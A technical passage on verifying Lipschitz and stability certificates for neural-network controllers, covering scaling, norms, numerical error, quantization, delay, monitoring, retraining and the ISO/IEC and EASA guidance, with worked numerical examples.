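If one temperature hardly varied in the training data and has a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, the bound allows an error of 0.5 °C on that sensor alone to move the valve by 100 points, its whole range. The smallest standard deviation is therefore worth checking first.

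The scaling constants belong in the certificate with the weights. If someone recomputes them from new data and s_in falls to 4 °C, the bound rises to 5 points per °C even though the weights have not changed. Normalization also moves the zero point, so if a proof assumes that zero input gives zero output, that assumption holds at the average training temperatures, which may not be the set point.

### Norms

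If each of n sensors can be off by up to e, the Euclidean size of the error can reach √n·e. For 16 sensors with errors of up to 0.5 °C, that is 2 °C, so the valve can move by 8 points. An assessor who overlooked both the scaling and the norm would expect only 0.5 points.

Some networks reach this limit. A network that adds up n inputs and divides the sum by √n has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 1, but raising every input by 1 raises its output by √n. An engineer can test for this by shifting each sensor reading by 0.5 °C in the direction that opens the valve.

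A peak-norm bound can be too small by a factor of up to √m when used as a Euclidean bound for a network with m outputs.

### Matrix norms and solver results

Power iteration's estimates of a spectral norm can appear to settle long before they are accurate. For a matrix with singular values of 3 and 1, and a starting vector with a component of only 0.001 in the direction the matrix stretches most, the successive estimates are 1.000, 1.000, 1.026, 1.94 and 2.97. A program that stops when two estimates agree to three decimals would return 1, when the true norm is 3.

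A full singular value decomposition avoids this problem and takes only milliseconds for a matrix with 128 rows and columns. The assessor should run it on the weights in the deployed file. Some training libraries store the unnormalized matrix and divide it by its norm each time the network runs. If the export omits that division, the deployed network can be much steeper than the certified one.

Semidefinite solvers satisfy an LMI only up to a small tolerance, and at the best bound an eigenvalue is usually exactly zero. For the two-neuron network used earlier to explain LipSDP, setting the multipliers and ρ to 1 gives two eigenvalues of zero, so a tiny rounding error can make one positive. Raising the multipliers to 1.01 and ρ to 1.03 brings every eigenvalue below −0.013 and raises the bound only from 1 to 1.015. Interval arithmetic, which computes lower and upper limits for every intermediate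 result, can easily confirm a margin of that size.

### Rounding and quantization

In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) used rounding errors to break certificates for classifiers. Each certificate gave a radius within which no change to the input should alter the predicted class, but they found changes within it that did. Their attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time on random linear classifiers and up to 15% on a neural network. They propose interval arithmetic as the remedy. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes similar attacks on networks that had passed verification.

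Classifiers are especially vulnerable because crossing a decision boundary by any amount changes the answer. For a controller with a continuous output, it is usually enough to add a term to the bound. If the deployed program's output is never more than η from the exact network's, then inputs a and b give outputs that differ by at most

L·‖a − b‖ + 2η

In a loop that contracts by a factor α < 1 at each step, rounding errors of up to η per step can move the state by at most η/(1 − α) in the long run. With η = 0.01, this bound is 0.1 for α = 0.9 but 10 for α = 0.999. If a proof only shows that α is slightly below 1, the deployed system therefore needs much more accurate arithmetic to guarantee the same bound.

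Quantization stores the weights with fewer digits, which also changes the network's slope. Suppose a layer has 128 × 128 weights between −0.5 and 0.5. With 8 bits per weight, the possible values are 0.0039 apart, so rounding moves each weight by at most 0.002. In the worst case this adds 0.25 to the layer's spectral norm, although random errors would typically add less than 0.03. Computing the norm of the quantized matrix directly makes these estimates unnecessary.

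### Sampling time and delay

A delay in the computation can destabilize a loop that sampling alone would leave stable. Take the plant dx/dt = u with the controller u = −8x. If the computer updates u every 0.15 seconds, the loop becomes

x⁺ = (1 − 8 × 0.15)·x = −0.2x

which is still stable. But if the calculation takes a whole period, each input depends on the previous measurement, and the resulting oscillation grows by about 10% per step. A simulation without the delay would not reveal this. The assessor should therefore compare the time stamps of measurements and commands on the actual hardware.

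### Leaving the region

If a proof covers only a limited region, the software has to check at every step that the plant's state is still inside that region. It has to raise an alarm early enough for a backup controller to recover the plant.

In an earlier example, the plant x⁺ = 1.1x + u had inputs limited to 1 in magnitude, and no controller could bring it back from beyond x = 10. Suppose that detecting a fault and switching controllers takes three steps, during which the faulty controller applies u = 1. The state then goes from x to 1.331x + 3.31, which is below 10 only if x was below about 5. The alarm limit therefore has to be about half the recovery limit, or lower if there are disturbances.

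Checking each signal separately may not be enough. Two temperatures can both be within their usual ranges but form a combination that the proof does not cover.

### A plant that ages

Bearings wear and pipes clog, so a bound on the model error that was correct at commissioning can become wrong. The most useful quantity to monitor is the one-step prediction error, the difference between each new measurement and the model's prediction from the previous measurement.

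The alarm threshold has to allow for measurement noise. If each measured state can be off by c and the model has a Lipschitz constant L, a correct error limit w permits differences of up to

w + (1 + L)·c

With w = 0.01, c = 0.002 and L = 1.2, the threshold is 0.0144. Because noise can also hide part of the model error, an alarm is certain only when that error exceeds 0.0188. The designer should therefore use 0.0188 to calculate the constraint margins, so that the guarantee holds until the alarm.

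For a deterministic bound, one confirmed violation refutes the assumption. Testing a statistical bound that allows violations in 1% of steps requires counting them. If the bound holds, 1,000 independent steps should produce at most about 10 violations on average, and the probability of 25 or more is below 1 in 10,000. Successive errors are rarely independent, so the count should use steps far enough apart to be approximately independent.

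Trends can give an earlier warning. If the largest weekly error starts at 0.004 and rises by 0.0005 a week, it will reach 0.01 after 12 weeks, which leaves time to service the plant or retrain the model.

The monitor has to measure the same error the proof bounds. Schimperna's MPC design, for example, assumes a bound on the output error of a simulation that is never corrected with measurements. An observer that corrects its state at every step can keep its prediction errors small while the uncorrected simulation drifts far from the plant, so the monitor also has to run the uncorrected simulation. No monitor can detect errors in states the plant has not visited.

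### Retraining and fallback

Retraining voids any certificate computed for the old weights. A direct parameterization preserves a Lipschitz bound or contraction through every update, but it does not preserve the limit on the model error, which came from testing the old network. A simple safeguard is to store a cryptographic hash of the weights, scaling constants and compiled program in the certificate, and to let the controller start only if the deployed system's hash matches.

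When a monitor raises an alarm, something else has to control the plant. With a residual model, setting the network's output to zero may be enough. Shi and colleagues did this for their baseline, and their drone still flew, though less accurately. Other plants need a separate backup controller with a proof that covers the state in which it takes over.

The backup controller should not depend on the sensor or model that caused the alarm. It should also stay in control until someone has found the cause, because rapid switching between two stable controllers can make the control loop unstable.

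### What standards and regulators ask

The main international standard on proving robustness properties is the second part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023, still the current edition). Its terms can mislead control engineers because it defines "stability" as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change, and "sensitivity" as the extent to which the output varies. Both are closer to Lipschitz continuity than to BIBO stability.

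ISO/IEC require a stability criterion to hold throughout a stated domain, not just on test examples. A proved Lipschitz bound fits this requirement well, but it doesn't guarantee that the closed loop is stable. The controller u = −2.5x has a Lipschitz constant of only 2.5, yet it turns the plant x⁺ = x + u into x⁺ = −1.5x, which diverges.

Reachability, as the standard defines it, is closer to a closed-loop guarantee. It concerns whether a system can reach a given set of states in its environment. A proof that a drone cannot hit the ground within ten seconds is valuable, but it does not give an input-output gain or a bound for later times.

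In a draft third part on statistical methods, ISO/IEC (2025) describe reachability as the case where the network operates in a loop. They warn that sampled sequences can miss those that lead to the states in question. They recommend using sampled estimates of local Lipschitz constants only to compare networks. They also call for tests after a change of arithmetic and regular checks on operational data. Networks that keep learning need tests on both old and new data.

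EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, gives more detailed guidance on deployment in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024). EASA asks applicants to verify stability across the model's whole operating domain, first for the trained model and then for the version running on the target hardware. It also asks them to assess the effects of quantization and check that converting the model preserved its properties. EASA does not yet accept systems that learn during operation.

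Applicants are expected to demonstrate stability through test cases with disturbed inputs, and they define the acceptable levels themselves. Tests leave gaps that a Lipschitz bound could help to close. EASA considers formal methods promising for robustness but limited so far to local evaluations. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, its study with Collins Aerospace, found that formal methods can support several of the certification objectives.

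These stability objectives concern how the network responds to its inputs, not how the closed loop responds. EASA leaves verification of the complete system to established aviation methods, so any closed-loop proof has to be part of that work. One exception to this focus on the network alone is a draft handbook from the European space standards body (ECSS, 2023), which includes the robustness of a closed loop driven by a neural network.

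The aviation guidance is still changing. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 for comment, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. A separate regulatory proposal from November 2025 covers AI trustworthiness more generally, and Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that requirements for specific areas of aviation would follow. In a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect data drift and declining performance after deployment.

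An assessor who needs a closed-loop guarantee for an existing neural controller has to look beyond these documents. Zenati and Aouf (2026), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach*, compare the network's loop with a trusted reference loop. They use quadratic constraints to describe the plant's uncertainty and bound the worst-case difference between the two loops' outputs. One of their bounds has the form

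peak output difference < σ · √(‖d‖² + ‖x̂‖²)

where d is the disturbance, x̂ is the reference loop's state, and both have finite energy norms. They demonstrate the method on a robot arm and on a lander with aerodynamic forces based on data about the Martian atmosphere.

The norms also matter. With σ = 0.05, ‖x̂‖ = 3 and a constant disturbance of 0.2, the bound is 0.18 after 100 seconds but about 1.0 after 10,000 seconds. The bound may be tight enough for a landing that takes a few minutes, but not for a heating process that runs for months.
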